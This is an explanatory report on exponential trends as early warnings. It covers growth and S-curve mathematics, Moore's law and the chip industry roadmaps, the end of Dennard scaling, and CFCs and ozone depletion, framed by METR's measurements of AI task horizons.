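# Exponential trends as early warnings: when they were heeded or ignored, and what that suggests for AI task horizons

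## What an exponential warning is and what counts as heeding it

A quantity on an exponential trend grows by a constant percentage per unit of time, so it doubles at regular intervals. The length of that interval is its doubling time. Some dangers begin as a quantity that is still harmlessly small but keeps doubling, such as infections at the start of an epidemic or the output of a chemical that lingers in the atmosphere. An exponential warning is the claim that such a quantity will reach a harmful level by a predictable date if nobody changes course. Governments and companies have acted early on some of these warnings and late or never on others, and some were wrong.

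The subject is current again because of a trend in AI task horizons. A task horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by METR, the research non-profit that publishes the main series of horizon estimates, estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, and that an AI system typically spends far less time on the task than the human does.

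### Growth, delay and lead time

If N0 is the quantity today and T is its doubling time, then after a time t the quantity is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

If 1,000 infections double every three days, they double ten times in 30 days and reach about a million (1,000 × 2^10 = 1,024,000). The outbreak adds 1,000 infections in the first three days and more than 500,000 in the last three. A straight line through the counts on days 0 and 3 would give 11,000 on day 30. Many people project growth in roughly this way, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias.

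On a logarithmic plot, equal distances up the axis stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1,000 to 2,000 is as tall as the step from 500,000 to a million. An exponential trend appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

The formula also implies that if a measure will stop the growth, postponing it by a time d multiplies the level at which growth stops by 2^(d/T). With a doubling time of three days, waiting a week multiplies that level by 2^(7/3), or about 5. The factor is the same at 1,000 infections as at 100,000, though the delay looks less serious at 1,000.

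Growth of 3% a year is also exponential, with a doubling time of about 23 years. At that rate, waiting a week adds less than 0.1%, and waiting a decade adds about a third. Delay can still be harmful, depending on how long the remedy takes relative to the doubling time. If a country needs 25 years to replace its power stations, a quantity growing at 3% a year will slightly more than double in the meantime.

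Some of the delay is outside anyone's control. In *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every three days before countermeasures, and that the effect of physical distancing typically took at least nine days to show in the data. In nine days, cases would double three times, an eightfold increase. Daily confirmed cases in the United Kingdom rose by about that much in the nine days after the government advised people with symptoms to isolate themselves. Faster measurement can remove part of the delay. In a simulated outbreak in *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions*, basing policy on two-day-old test results instead of 14-day-old hospital data led to 80% fewer cumulative cases and required slightly weaker restrictions on average.

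Lead time is the time between a credible warning and the last moment when anyone can still prevent the harm. Suppose that hospitals in the example fail at a million infections, and that any measure takes nine days to work. The last useful day to act is then day 21, when there are 128,000 infections, about an eighth of the number at which hospitals fail. A warning on day 0 gives three weeks of lead time, while a warning on day 15, when there are 32,000 infections, gives six days. Anyone who waits until the wards are full acts more than a week too late.

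### Why early data cannot tell an exponential from an S-curve

No physical quantity doubles forever. The usual alternative is an S-curve, also called a logistic or sigmoid curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. Its inflection point is where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the quantity y grows at the rate

k × (1 − y/L) × y

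where L is the ceiling and k the initial growth rate. While y is tiny beside L, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and drops out, which leaves k × y, the equation of an exponential. The ceiling is in the formula from the first day but has almost no effect on the early numbers.

The table follows two logistic outbreaks and a pure exponential. All three start at 1,000 infections with an initial doubling time of three days.

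| Day | S-curve, ceiling 200,000 | S-curve, ceiling 20 million | Pure exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,990 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 6 | 3,940 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 9 | 7,730 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 12 | 14,900 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 21 | 78,300 | 127,000 | 128,000 |
| 30 | 167,000 | 974,000 | 1,024,000 |
| 45 | 199,000 | 12.4 million | 32.8 million |

On day 9 the two S-curves differ by about 3%, which is too small to detect given ordinary reporting errors, although one outbreak will end up a hundred times larger than the other. The difference becomes plain around day 21, when the smaller outbreak is close to its inflection point and the larger one will keep accelerating for another three weeks.

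Early data on a growing process may reveal little or nothing about where growth will stop. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) construct a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential up to half the ceiling and only then begin to slow. Below that point, you could not tell one ceiling from another even with infinitely many perfect measurements. When the ceiling does affect the early data, noise makes the effect hard to detect. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) fits a logistic model to data from the early and middle stages of growth and gets an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling. For the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the final size stabilized only once the data ran slightly past the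 turning point, when an estimate is much less useful as a warning.

Spain in March 2020 shows how uncertain forecasts could be when people had to decide. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model to the country's official figures up to 29 March, two weeks into a strict lockdown. The model matched the past well, but its 95% range for the future ran from a curve that flattened to one that kept growing exponentially. It gave only a 26% probability that the measures then in force would produce a peak. The peak came around 18 April, after the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March. The uncertainty persisted when they repeated the exercise on error-free synthetic data, so better counting would not have removed it. The visible bend in the curve was not a reliable sign that growth would stop, because in their model a weak lockdown also bends the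 curve, which then resumes exponential growth at a lower rate.

Fitted S-curves also tend to predict levelling off too early. Sandberg and colleagues report that they typically place the inflection point close to the present, and that early estimates of the ceiling drift towards twice the current level. They cite "peak oil" as the perennial example. For decades, analysts predicted an imminent peak in world production, but production kept rising. A fit that shows a young trend about to level off therefore deserves suspicion, which is partly why METR declines to fit a logistic curve to its AI series. But early data do not show that the doubling will continue either, and this weakens the case for alarm.

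Information about the ceiling therefore has to come from outside the curve. An epidemic cannot infect more people than there are. The Zika modellers could argue that the turning point would probably come before May, because mosquito numbers in Brazil fall sharply from that month. The main remedy Sandberg and colleagues recommend is knowing what drives the growth and what it will run out of.

### What a decision-maker may doubt

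Someone who receives an exponential warning can doubt the measurement, the extrapolation, or the harm that is supposed to follow. People who say they are unconvinced often don't make clear which of these they doubt, which matters because different evidence is relevant to each.

Measurement errors do less damage than one might expect. If a count is too low by a constant factor, the line on a logarithmic plot sits lower but keeps its slope. Pellis and colleagues used this to defend their growth estimates against the charge that countries were missing most infections. The error does change the dates. If there were really ten times as many infections as the 1,000 in the example, the million would arrive about ten days sooner. A reporting rate that changes over time is more serious, because it distorts the slope. The dates can move much further when the trend is slower. Lee (2026), in *Why it's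 getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for the task horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in February 2026, ran from 5 hours to 66. That thirteenfold range equals about two years of growth at one doubling every seven months.

Even perfect measurements can leave doubt about whether an exponential trend will continue, because the early part of an S-curve looks almost the same as an exponential. More data of the same kind will not resolve that doubt until growth has begun to slow, so in practice, waiting for more data means waiting for the inflection point.

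Whether the trend will cause harm is also a separate claim, and the curve is not evidence for or against it. A quantity can rise exactly as forecast without hurting anyone. METR itself warns that a task horizon of eight hours would not mean AI can automate all jobs, because METR's test tasks are self-contained and well specified and most paid work is neither. A minister could accept METR's data and trend line and still reasonably ask how reaching that horizon would affect people.

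### Forecasts that alter what they forecast

Most exponential warnings rest on a no-action projection, a forecast of what would happen if nobody changed course. This differs from a prediction of what will happen, because its author may expect people to respond and may publish the projection to prompt them to.

A self-fulfilling forecast comes true partly because people act on it, as when every supplier in an industry plans for the same rate of improvement and so delivers it. If people's actions instead make the forecast fail, it is self-defeating. Sandberg and colleagues remark that an epidemic forecast has succeeded when the response to it makes it look too gloomy in retrospect.

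That is right, but a self-defeating forecast is hard to tell from a false alarm, because in both cases someone predicted a disaster and none came. To distinguish them, we need to know whether growth slowed before or after people acted and, if possible, what happened where nobody acted. Without such evidence, a forecaster can claim any failed forecast as a success.

Often, though, a projection produces no response until something else happens, such as a focusing event, which is a sudden, visible event that puts a known problem on the political agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes how he contrasted these events with indicators, the statistics that track a problem but often don't attract enough attention on their own. Thomas Birkland's 1997 definition adds that the public and policymakers learn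 of the event at virtually the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, for instance, ended a long deadlock in the United States Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

An exponential trend is an indicator in this sense, so it is less likely than a disaster to put an issue on the political agenda, unless it is very fast. DeLeo and colleagues note that when indicators accumulate within weeks or months, as in the Ebola epidemic of 2014, they can have much the same effect as a disaster.

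### The test, and the danger of hindsight

In this report, a warning counts as heeded if someone with the power to act did so because of the projected value, before the harm was visible. Visible harm means damage that people can already observe, not just a rise in the quantity itself. A warning counts as ignored if it reached people with that power and they did not act on it before the harm was visible. The hardest condition to meet is that the projection caused the action. A government that bans a product because of a scandal or for trade reasons has not heeded the trend, even if the ban solves the problem. Showing that a warning was heeded therefore requires dates and the reasons people recorded at the time. Many cases will be mixed, with one country or company acting on a projection that others ignored.

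Calling a warning "heeded" or "ignored" does not imply that it was correct. "Ignored" easily sounds like an accusation, because a warning presumes a bad outcome if nobody heeds it and, as the University of Bath's *Do Warnings Work?* observes, shifts some of the responsibility onto people who may never have asked for the advice. But some warnings that people ignored were false, and so were some that they heeded at great expense.

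This is easy to forget because people remember warnings that came before a catastrophe better than warnings about trends that levelled off. Suppose experts raise the alarm about a hundred rising trends and ten end in disaster. A historian who starts from the disasters will find ten correct warnings and may conclude that such warnings deserve belief, even though nine in ten did not come true.

The largest collection of this kind is *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. Most of its cases are what the agency calls false negatives, in which warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. For the first volume, the agency asked contributors to judge decisions by the spirit of the times, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. It also looked for false positives,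 in which precautions had proved unnecessary, but found none that it thought strong enough to include. To fill that gap, the second volume examined 88 alleged false alarms, the website Irish Environment reports. That search was for needless regulation, so it would tend to miss false alarms that nobody acted on. A fair comparison should therefore include forecasts that overshot, such as those for population, swine flu and Ebola, as well as chlorofluorocarbons and carbon dioxide, though no list drawn up afterwards can show how often exponential warnings come true.

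## Moore's law as a planning target for the chip industry, 1965 to 2016

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles every year or two. It began in 1965 as one engineer's extrapolation from a few data points. By the 1990s, chip makers and their suppliers were using it to set dates for technology they would need 15 years later.

### The 1965 forecast

Gordon Moore was director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chip maker, when *Electronics* magazine asked him to forecast the next ten years of his industry. Integrated circuits, which combine many transistors and other components on one piece of silicon, were only a few years old. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that the military was the main customer because an integrated circuit still cost more than the same circuit wired together from separate parts. Critics argued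 that integrated circuits would never get cheaper, because only 10 to 20% of the transistors coming off the line worked. Even at 20%, a circuit of eight transistors would work with a probability of 0.2^8, or about one in 400,000.

Moore replied with a curve showing how the cost per component changed with the number of components on a chip. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) explains that packaging a chip then cost more than making the silicon inside it, so putting twice as many components into one package roughly halved the cost of each. Beyond a certain size, defects ruined so many chips that the saving disappeared. At any given time, therefore, one number of components per chip gave the lowest cost per component, and that number was rising as manufacturing improved.

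Moore plotted the number of components per chip against time. His first point was a single transistor from 1959, and his last was a device with about 60 components that Fairchild had in its laboratory but had not yet put on sale. The plot had five points, according to *1965*, a page by the Computer History Museum, and on a logarithmic scale they lay close to a line that doubled every year. Moore extended the line for ten more years, another thousandfold increase, to about 65,000 components in 1975. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), he presented this figure as the number at which each component would be cheapest. He was cautious about the longer term but saw no reason why the rate should change much for at least ten years, according to the passage reprinted in the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*.

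Other industry executives also made forecasts at a conference in 1964. One from Texas Instruments predicted that in about a decade the industry would be making 750 million logic gates (the basic switching circuits of a computer) a year. One from Westinghouse predicted 250,000 gates on a single wafer, the disc of silicon on which manufacturers make many chips at once. A third, from Motorola, put the cost of a processed wafer at $10. Moore later pointed out that these figures meant the industry could make its entire annual output for $30,000. At the time, he admired the Texas Instruments forecast but thought the Westinghouse one ridiculous, since his own team was struggling to make a handful of gates. The Texas Instruments forecast turned out to be far too low, and the industry eventually reached the number of gates per wafer that Westinghouse's executive had predicted.

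Moore's forecast of ten doublings in ten years was close. Complexity doubled nine times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, which left it at about half the predicted number. He was less accurate about how the industry would get there. He had argued that manufacturers could reach 65,000 components by building much larger circuits with existing feature sizes, but as Flamm notes, they also made the components much smaller. A trend can continue for reasons its forecaster did not foresee, so an accurate forecast is weak evidence that the forecaster understands the cause.

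### The 1975 revision

By 1975 Moore had co-founded Intel, and at an engineering conference that year he worked out where the growth had come from. Yearly doubling since 1959 implied a 65,000-fold increase. Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributed part of it to finer lines, which had shrunk from about 25 micrometres to 5. Chips had also become larger. In Flamm's reconstruction of the calculation, smaller features accounted for a factor of 32 and larger chips for a factor of 20, which left a factor of about 100 to explain:

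65,000 ≈ 32 × 20 × 100

Moore called the remaining factor "cleverness", by which he mainly meant removing wasted space from the layout. He expected it to run out because his newest data point, a type of memory chip called a charge-coupled device (CCD), already had its active areas as close together as possible. He thought better layouts could contribute at most another factor of four.

The new doubling time follows from these factors. The number of components per chip had doubled 16 times in 16 years. Smaller features and larger chips accounted for a little over nine of those doublings (32 × 20 = 640, and 2^9 = 512), and cleverness for the rest. Without cleverness, the same progress in feature size and chip size would give one doubling about every 21 months. Moore rounded cleverness's share up to half and predicted a doubling every two years.

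Moore predicted the new slope roughly correctly but got its starting date wrong. Intel was developing larger CCD memories, so he expected yearly doubling to continue for some time and allowed five years for the change. But stray radiation from the packaging material erased data in these chips, Intel abandoned them, and the slowdown began at once. "I knew too much," Moore wrote in 2006. Looking beyond a curve for information about its future is usually good advice, but Moore had relied partly on a product plan that failed.

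Moore also extrapolated the diameter of silicon wafers in 1975. A colleague later told him that his trend implied a 57-inch wafer by 2000. The largest wafers in use when Moore told the story were 300 millimetres across, or about 12 inches. Engineers now joke about the wafer forecast, although Moore made it the same way as the component forecast that became Moore's law, by extending a line on the same kind of graph paper.

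### How a forecast became a schedule

Accounts differ on when companies began to plan around the trend. The historian Christophe Lécuyer argues that Moore used it as a management tool at Fairchild and then at Intel. Moore told an interviewer in 2005 that he doubted anyone had planned a business around his 1975 forecast. Both accounts could be right if Moore used the trend to guide his own engineers before other companies took notice. The last data point in his 1965 forecast was an unreleased Fairchild product, so his forecasts were at least partly tied to his company's plans from the start.

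In the late 1970s and 1980s, competition in memory chips turned the trend into something closer to an industry timetable. The main product was dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), a computer's working memory. It first appeared in 1970 with 1,024 bits per chip, and manufacturers typically released a new generation with four times the capacity every three years. This rate, equivalent to doubling every 18 months, became the popular version of Moore's law. Flamm describes the 18-month figure as the average of Moore's optimistic 1965 prediction and his overly pessimistic 1975 one.

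New manufacturing equipment arrived on the same three-year cycle. The most important equipment was for photolithography, which uses light to project the circuit pattern onto silicon. Each generation reduced the width of the smallest feature by about 30%, which roughly halved the area of each component (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). A chip with four times as many components would therefore only double in size. If a square centimetre of finished silicon costs the same as before, the cost per component falls by half. On these simplified figures from Flamm, a company one generation behind would pay about twice as much per component as its competitors.

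Moore compared the chip business to real estate. Silicon had sold for around a billion dollars an acre throughout his career, so the company that fitted the most components onto each acre had the lowest costs. He called falling behind "competitively catastrophic" because a company would lose on both cost and performance.

In the early 1980s, many American companies delayed their 64-kilobit memory chips because they were trying out techniques intended for the next generation. Japanese companies improved their existing designs instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they held about three-quarters of the world DRAM market.

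Flamm interprets Moore's law in this period as a "self-reinforcing expectations mechanism". A company kept to the timetable because it expected its competitors to keep to it, even if a slower pace would have been more profitable for all of them. Each generation that arrived on time gave companies more reason to expect the same of the next one.

### SEMATECH and the roadmaps

Companies find it harder to coordinate through mutual expectation alone when a new chip requires dozens of technologies from different suppliers. A lithography machine is of little use without light-sensitive coatings that can match its precision, and a supplier that is ready three years early has no customers yet. In 1987 the American industry began to agree explicitly on when these technologies should be ready.

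SEMATECH was a research consortium of American chip makers with a budget of about $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department. The government became involved after a 1987 Defense Science Board report described the decline of the country's chip makers as a possible security problem. According to Spencer and Seidel's *International Technology Roadmaps* (2004), about 20 planners from the future member companies led a series of workshops between June 1987 and March 1988 to plan the consortium's work. The first, in Monterey, California, identified topics for about 30 more, including lithography, etching, cleaning and packaging.

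Planners started from the chip features they wanted by a certain year and worked back to the decisions needed at the time. The lithography group concluded that new exposure machines took so long to develop that the industry had to choose quickly if it wanted features of 0.35 micrometres by 1993. The group considered X-rays among other options, but did not foresee that the existing optical method could produce features that small. The industry settled on that method only in 1994. SEMATECH nevertheless demonstrated a 0.35-micrometre process by the end of 1993, so the target had been more useful than the group's guesses about how to reach it.

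In 1991, a federal advisory committee asked whether the industry could get roughly one generation ahead of the trend by 2000. Nearly 100 people from companies, universities and government drew up a plan to do it. Engineers generally thought it was possible, but companies doubted it was worth the money.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, then took over the planning, with Moore as chairman of its technology committee. In November 1992, about 200 people met in Irving, Texas, to write a roadmap for the next 15 years. The table shows some of the roadmap's targets.

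| Year | Smallest feature (micrometres) | Memory per DRAM chip | Logic gates per chip | Wafer processing cost per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 0.5 | 16 megabits | 300,000 | $4.00 |
| 1995 | 0.35 | 64 megabits | 800,000 | $3.90 |
| 1998 | 0.25 | 256 megabits | 2 million | $3.80 |
| 2001 | 0.18 | 1 gigabit | 5 million | $3.70 |
| 2004 | 0.12 | 4 gigabits | 10 million | $3.60 |
| 2007 | 0.10 | 16 gigabits | 20 million | $3.50 |

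Each supplier could read its own targets from a row of the roadmap. For 2001, lithography companies needed machines that could print features of 0.18 micrometres, and designers needed a way to lay out and test five million gates. The roadmap also divided the processing cost among the steps, with 35% for lithography, or about $1.30 per square centimetre in 2001, so a machine could meet the technical target and still be too expensive for the plan. Silicon suppliers mainly needed to know the wafer diameter. The 1992 roadmap gave a range of 200 to 400 millimetres for the later generations, and its 1994 successor specified 300 millimetres for the chips due from 2001.

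In 1992 the participants also concluded that the industry was investing too much in fabrication compared with design, testing and packaging, and SEMATECH's board started new programmes in those three areas the following year.

For the 1994 edition, the organisers assumed that Moore's law, stated as a fourfold increase every three years, would hold for another 15 years. Many experts objected that this would be extremely difficult, but they could not agree on when or how the trend would slow, so it remained the basis of the plan. Planners facing any exponential have this problem. A forecast that the trend will slow at some point may well be true, but it is too vague for a supplier to design a machine around.

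The industry then moved faster than its own roadmap. The 1994 roadmap scheduled 0.25-micrometre features for 1998 and 0.13-micrometre features for 2004. According to Flamm, the first arrived a year early and the second came into use in 2001, three years early. Moore explained that once companies recognised the three-year cycle, they tried to get ahead of one another by moving to a two-year cycle. But Flamm notes that Korean and Taiwanese competitors were also putting pressure on American firms, and he thinks it may be impossible to separate the effect of coordinating research from the effect of announcing a faster target that suppliers found credible.

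The 1997 edition was the last purely American one. Its successor, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), also involved the industry associations of Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan.

### Law of nature, self-fulfilling forecast or moving target

Historians and economists disagree about why Moore's law held for so long. Flamm says there was no physical reason for the pace, although popular accounts often present it as a natural regularity that the industry discovered. The change from a three-year to a two-year cycle supports him, since competition between companies would not speed up a natural rate. Prices were also far less regular than component counts. Quality-adjusted DRAM prices fell by about 40% a year from 1975 to 1985, 20% a year in the following decade and 64% a year in the late 1990s.

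The Computer History Museum calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy. That description fits the 1990s, when hundreds of engineers wrote the trend into a plan and then carried it out, better than the first decade, when the forecast nearly came true without any sign that the industry as a whole was following it. Expecting an advance was also not always enough to produce it. Engineers wanted the CCD memories to work and had planned for them, but radiation made the chips useless.

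A more sceptical reading is that the law looks accurate because people kept revising it. The doubling time went from 12 months to 24 and then, in popular use, to 18. People also changed what they counted, from components on the cheapest chip to bits of memory, then to transistors in a microprocessor and sometimes its speed. Moore's 1975 graph has no points between 1965 and 1968, because he plotted only chips close to the limit of what was possible and could find none from those years. In 1977, two widely read articles by Robert Noyce, his co-founder at Intel, reproduced the graph without that explanation, and the trend looked smoother than the history of actual products.

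These revisions rule out a single law that held unchanged from 1965, but they are weaker evidence against the view that the industry later planned around Moore's law. Estimates of the doubling time seem to disagree partly because they use different measures. DRAM capacity per chip doubled every 18 months, but chips grew by about 40% per generation, so on Flamm's figures bits per unit of area doubled about every two years. The roadmaps also contained dated, numerical targets that anyone could check. The sceptical reading therefore works best for the period up to about 1980, and the self-fulfilling one for the period after 1992. For the years in between, Flamm's account of competitors who each expected the others to keep pace seems the most convincing, though nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Moore's law.

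### The clock-speed trend that failed

Moore's law is about the number of components on a chip, but for decades computers also became faster because individual transistors did. A chip works in steps set by a clock, and its clock speed is the number of steps per second. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* quotes Moore's 1965 observation that smaller circuits could run faster without using more power per unit of area. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM turned this observation into an exact rule, now known as Dennard scaling.

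The power a transistor uses for switching is roughly proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V the supply voltage and f the clock speed. Suppose that engineers divide every dimension and the voltage by a factor k. The capacitance then falls to C/k and the voltage to V/k, while the clock can run k times as fast. Power per transistor changes by (1/k) × (1/k²) × k, which is 1/k². The area of a transistor also falls to 1/k², so power per unit of area stays the same. With k at 1.4, one generation brings twice as many transistors on the same area, each 40% faster, and the chip gets no hotter.

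The rule depends on lowering the voltage, and by the early 2000s engineers could no longer lower it enough. A transistor is a switch that never turns off completely. As the voltage at which it turns on is lowered, the current that leaks through when it is off grows exponentially. Thin insulation added to the leakage. In the process that Intel was using by 2004, Moore wrote, one insulating layer was no thicker than a couple of molecules, and electrons tunnelled through it.

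If the voltage stays fixed while everything else shrinks as before, power per transistor is multiplied by (1/k) × k = 1, so it no longer falls. Each generation still fits twice as many transistors in the same area, so heat per unit of area doubles.

In February 2001 Patrick Gelsinger, a senior Intel executive, warned that if the existing trend continued, chips would reach the power density of a nuclear reactor around 2005 and that of a rocket nozzle around 2010. His projection assumed no change in chip design and was meant to show that change was necessary. Yet that June, Intel announced an experimental transistor that it said would lead to processors running at close to 20 gigahertz around 2007. Its fastest processor at the end of 2000 had run at 1.5 gigahertz.

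Intel kept developing designs built for high clock speeds until 2004, when it cancelled the planned successor to the Pentium 4 and, a few months later, a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4. The fastest Pentium 4 it sold ran at 3.8 gigahertz. From 2005, Intel and its rival AMD sold personal-computer processors with two cores, which are complete processors on the same chip. Reducing a core's clock speed and voltage by 20% each cuts its power use to 0.8³, or about half, of its original level. Two of these slower cores use about as much power as one fast core and can do up to 1.6 times as much work, but only if programmers can divide the task between them. Software that could not be divided stopped getting faster at the old rate.

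The number of transistors kept growing. Transistor counts and clock speeds had risen together for about 30 years, and both came from shrinking the same components, so they were easy to treat as one trend. But only the clock-speed trend depended on the voltage continuing to fall. The experts who understood this published their warning while product plans still assumed the old trend, and Intel changed those plans once heat had become a problem in chips it was already making.

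### The end of the roadmap, and why the industry followed it

The last ITRS report, published in July 2016, projected that the transistors in microprocessors would stop shrinking around 2021 because companies would find it cheaper to build upwards in layers. By then, only four companies were still making the most advanced logic chips, down from about 20 at the start of the century. Moore had described the pressure behind this in 2006, when he said that the price of manufacturing equipment was rising exponentially, faster than the industry's revenue. With so few chipmakers left, each could arrange its schedule directly with suppliers and had less need for a public one.

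Companies had several reasons to act on this trend for so long. Those that believed in it and invested in time sold the most profitable products, while those that lagged could lose most of a market, as the American memory makers did. The industry also controlled the outcome, since its own engineers produced the growth they were forecasting. A new generation every two or three years gave them regular evidence on whether the trend still held. Agreeing on the dates also cost little, with Spencer and Seidel putting the cost of the roadmap at about $1 million a year.

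Moore's law was an opportunity, not a danger, so it can't count as a warning that people heeded. It does show that large organisations can understand an exponential trend and invest based on where it will be in 15 years, at least when their engineers work with logarithmic plots every day. It is weak evidence about whether they would do so at their own expense. A company that acts early on a danger often pays for a benefit that goes mostly to others, and a competitor that waits may gain from the company's early action.

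Competition can also make it harder to slow down. The 1999 roadmap called for a return to the three-year cycle, but companies ignored it and brought out the next generation after two years.

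## Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer, 1974 to 1990

Chip makers acted on Moore's law because doing so was profitable. The warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) was harder to act on, because doing so meant giving up a useful product before anyone could show that it had done harm. CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that chemists developed in 1928 to replace the toxic and flammable gases in home refrigerators. They do not burn, poison or corrode, and they are cheap to make, so manufacturers also used them in spray cans, air conditioners, plastic foam and solvents for cleaning electronics. In 1974 two chemists warned that these gases would thin the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to halve production.

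### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. Most of it is in the stratosphere, which begins about 12 kilometres up. There it absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise damage crops and cause more skin cancer and cataracts.

Scientists found the problem with CFCs without looking for it, according to *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, the Senate committee testimony of the treaty's chief American negotiator (Benedick, 2005). In 1973, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone were studying the exhaust of NASA rockets when they worked out that chlorine in the stratosphere could go on destroying ozone for decades. They thought the stratosphere contained very little chlorine, but a year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California at Irvine, identified CFCs as a large and growing source.

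CFCs are so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down or washes them out. Over several years they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits chlorine atoms off them. Each chlorine atom then enters a cycle of two reactions:

Cl + O3 → ClO + O2

ClO + O → Cl + O2

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule. The second uses up a free oxygen atom, which might have formed new ozone, and releases the chlorine to start again. Chlorine is therefore a catalyst. Albritton, a US government atmospheric scientist, said in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, a talk given soon after the treaty, that one chlorine fragment can destroy up to 10,000 ozone molecules before some other reaction removes it.

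The stability that made CFCs safe to handle also makes delay costly. Prather, Ibrahim and colleagues, in *Future Chlorine-Bromine Loading and Ozone Depletion*, a chapter of the 1991 international ozone assessment, used an atmospheric lifetime of 55 years for CFC-11 and 116 years for CFC-12, the two most common types. If M is the mass of a gas in the atmosphere, E the amount released each year and τ its lifetime, the mass changes each year by

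E − M/τ

Of a tonne of CFC-12 released in 1985, about 650 kilograms would still be in the air in 2035.

The same formula shows why the concentration can keep rising even when emissions are steady. *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments of Ozone Layer Change* (1987), a United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) technical paper for the treaty talks, lists past emissions that add up to roughly 8 million tonnes of CFC-12 by 1985. Given a CFC-12 lifetime of 116 years, the atmosphere was removing about 70,000 tonnes a year, while people were releasing 431,000. Emissions would have had to fall by more than 80% to stop the concentration from rising.

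Ozone would therefore keep falling for some time even if every factory closed at once. Albritton told his audience that a modest cut now would achieve more in the long run than a drastic cut later, and that knowing this helped bring about the treaty.

### Growth, a fall and renewed growth

The table combines UNEP's emissions figures for CFC-11 and CFC-12. Emissions lag behind production because the gas in refrigerators and foam escapes slowly.

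| Year | Emissions (thousand tonnes) | Average yearly change since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 34 | |
| 1960 | 127 | +14% |
| 1965 | 268 | +16% |
| 1970 | 492 | +13% |
| 1975 | 758 | +9% |
| 1980 | 646 | −3% |
| 1985 | 729 | +2% |

For 20 years, emissions doubled about every five years. Extending that trend from 1970 would have produced a forecast of nearly 4 million tonnes for 1985, more than five times the actual figure.

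The trend broke mainly because Americans stopped buying aerosols. Rowland and Molina had called for a boycott of CFC spray cans, and the American market for them collapsed between 1976 and 1978. Benedick stressed in a 2001 address to physicists that the collapse came before any government regulation. In 1977 Congress authorised the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health, so the agency did not have to prove damage first. The United States then banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Sweden, Norway and Denmark also banned or restricted them.

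By the test in the first section, these consumers and governments heeded the warning. They acted on a projection, when nobody had detected any loss of ozone. But the sacrifice was easy, because more than half of all CFC production went into uses such as deodorants, noisemakers and toys, for which alternatives already existed. UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology and Economic Assessment Panels* (1999) calls these lower-value uses. Refrigerators and air conditioners had no ready substitute, and people kept buying them.

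The early success also weakened the case for doing more. Albritton recalled that for a while the problem looked as if it might go away without further action. American aerosols had been such a large part of the market that their disappearance hid growth elsewhere. Producers meanwhile promoted new uses, including CFC-113 as a solvent for the aerospace and electronics industries. CFC-113 emissions rose from 17,000 tonnes in 1970 to about 130,000 in 1985, nearly three doublings in 15 years. By the mid-1980s total CFC production was growing again at several per cent a year.

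### What the models projected

Governments had no firm estimate of how much damage CFCs would do. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer if emissions stayed constant. Its estimate rose to 16.5% in 1979, then fell to between 5 and 9% in 1982 and between 2 and 4% in 1984. The estimates changed because laboratories had remeasured the speeds of important reactions and modellers had added reactions they had previously left out. The atmosphere itself had changed little.

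The low estimates of ozone loss in these reports assumed that CFC emissions would not grow, but by 1984 they were growing again. A minister who followed the reports could still reasonably have concluded by then that the danger was shrinking. DuPont, the largest producer, had wound down its search for substitutes around 1980.

In 1984, American agencies and several international partners began an assessment by about 150 scientists, which produced three volumes of nearly 1,100 pages. It gave the negotiators a common set of results, and they considered continued growth of several per cent a year, growth at half that rate, and a freeze. Albritton reported that with growth of 3% a year, the world would lose about 10% of its column ozone (all the ozone above a given point on the ground) in less than 75 years. Under a freeze, the loss over 75 years would be about 1 to 2%. He called the growth scenario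 "a very strong motivation" for convening the talks.

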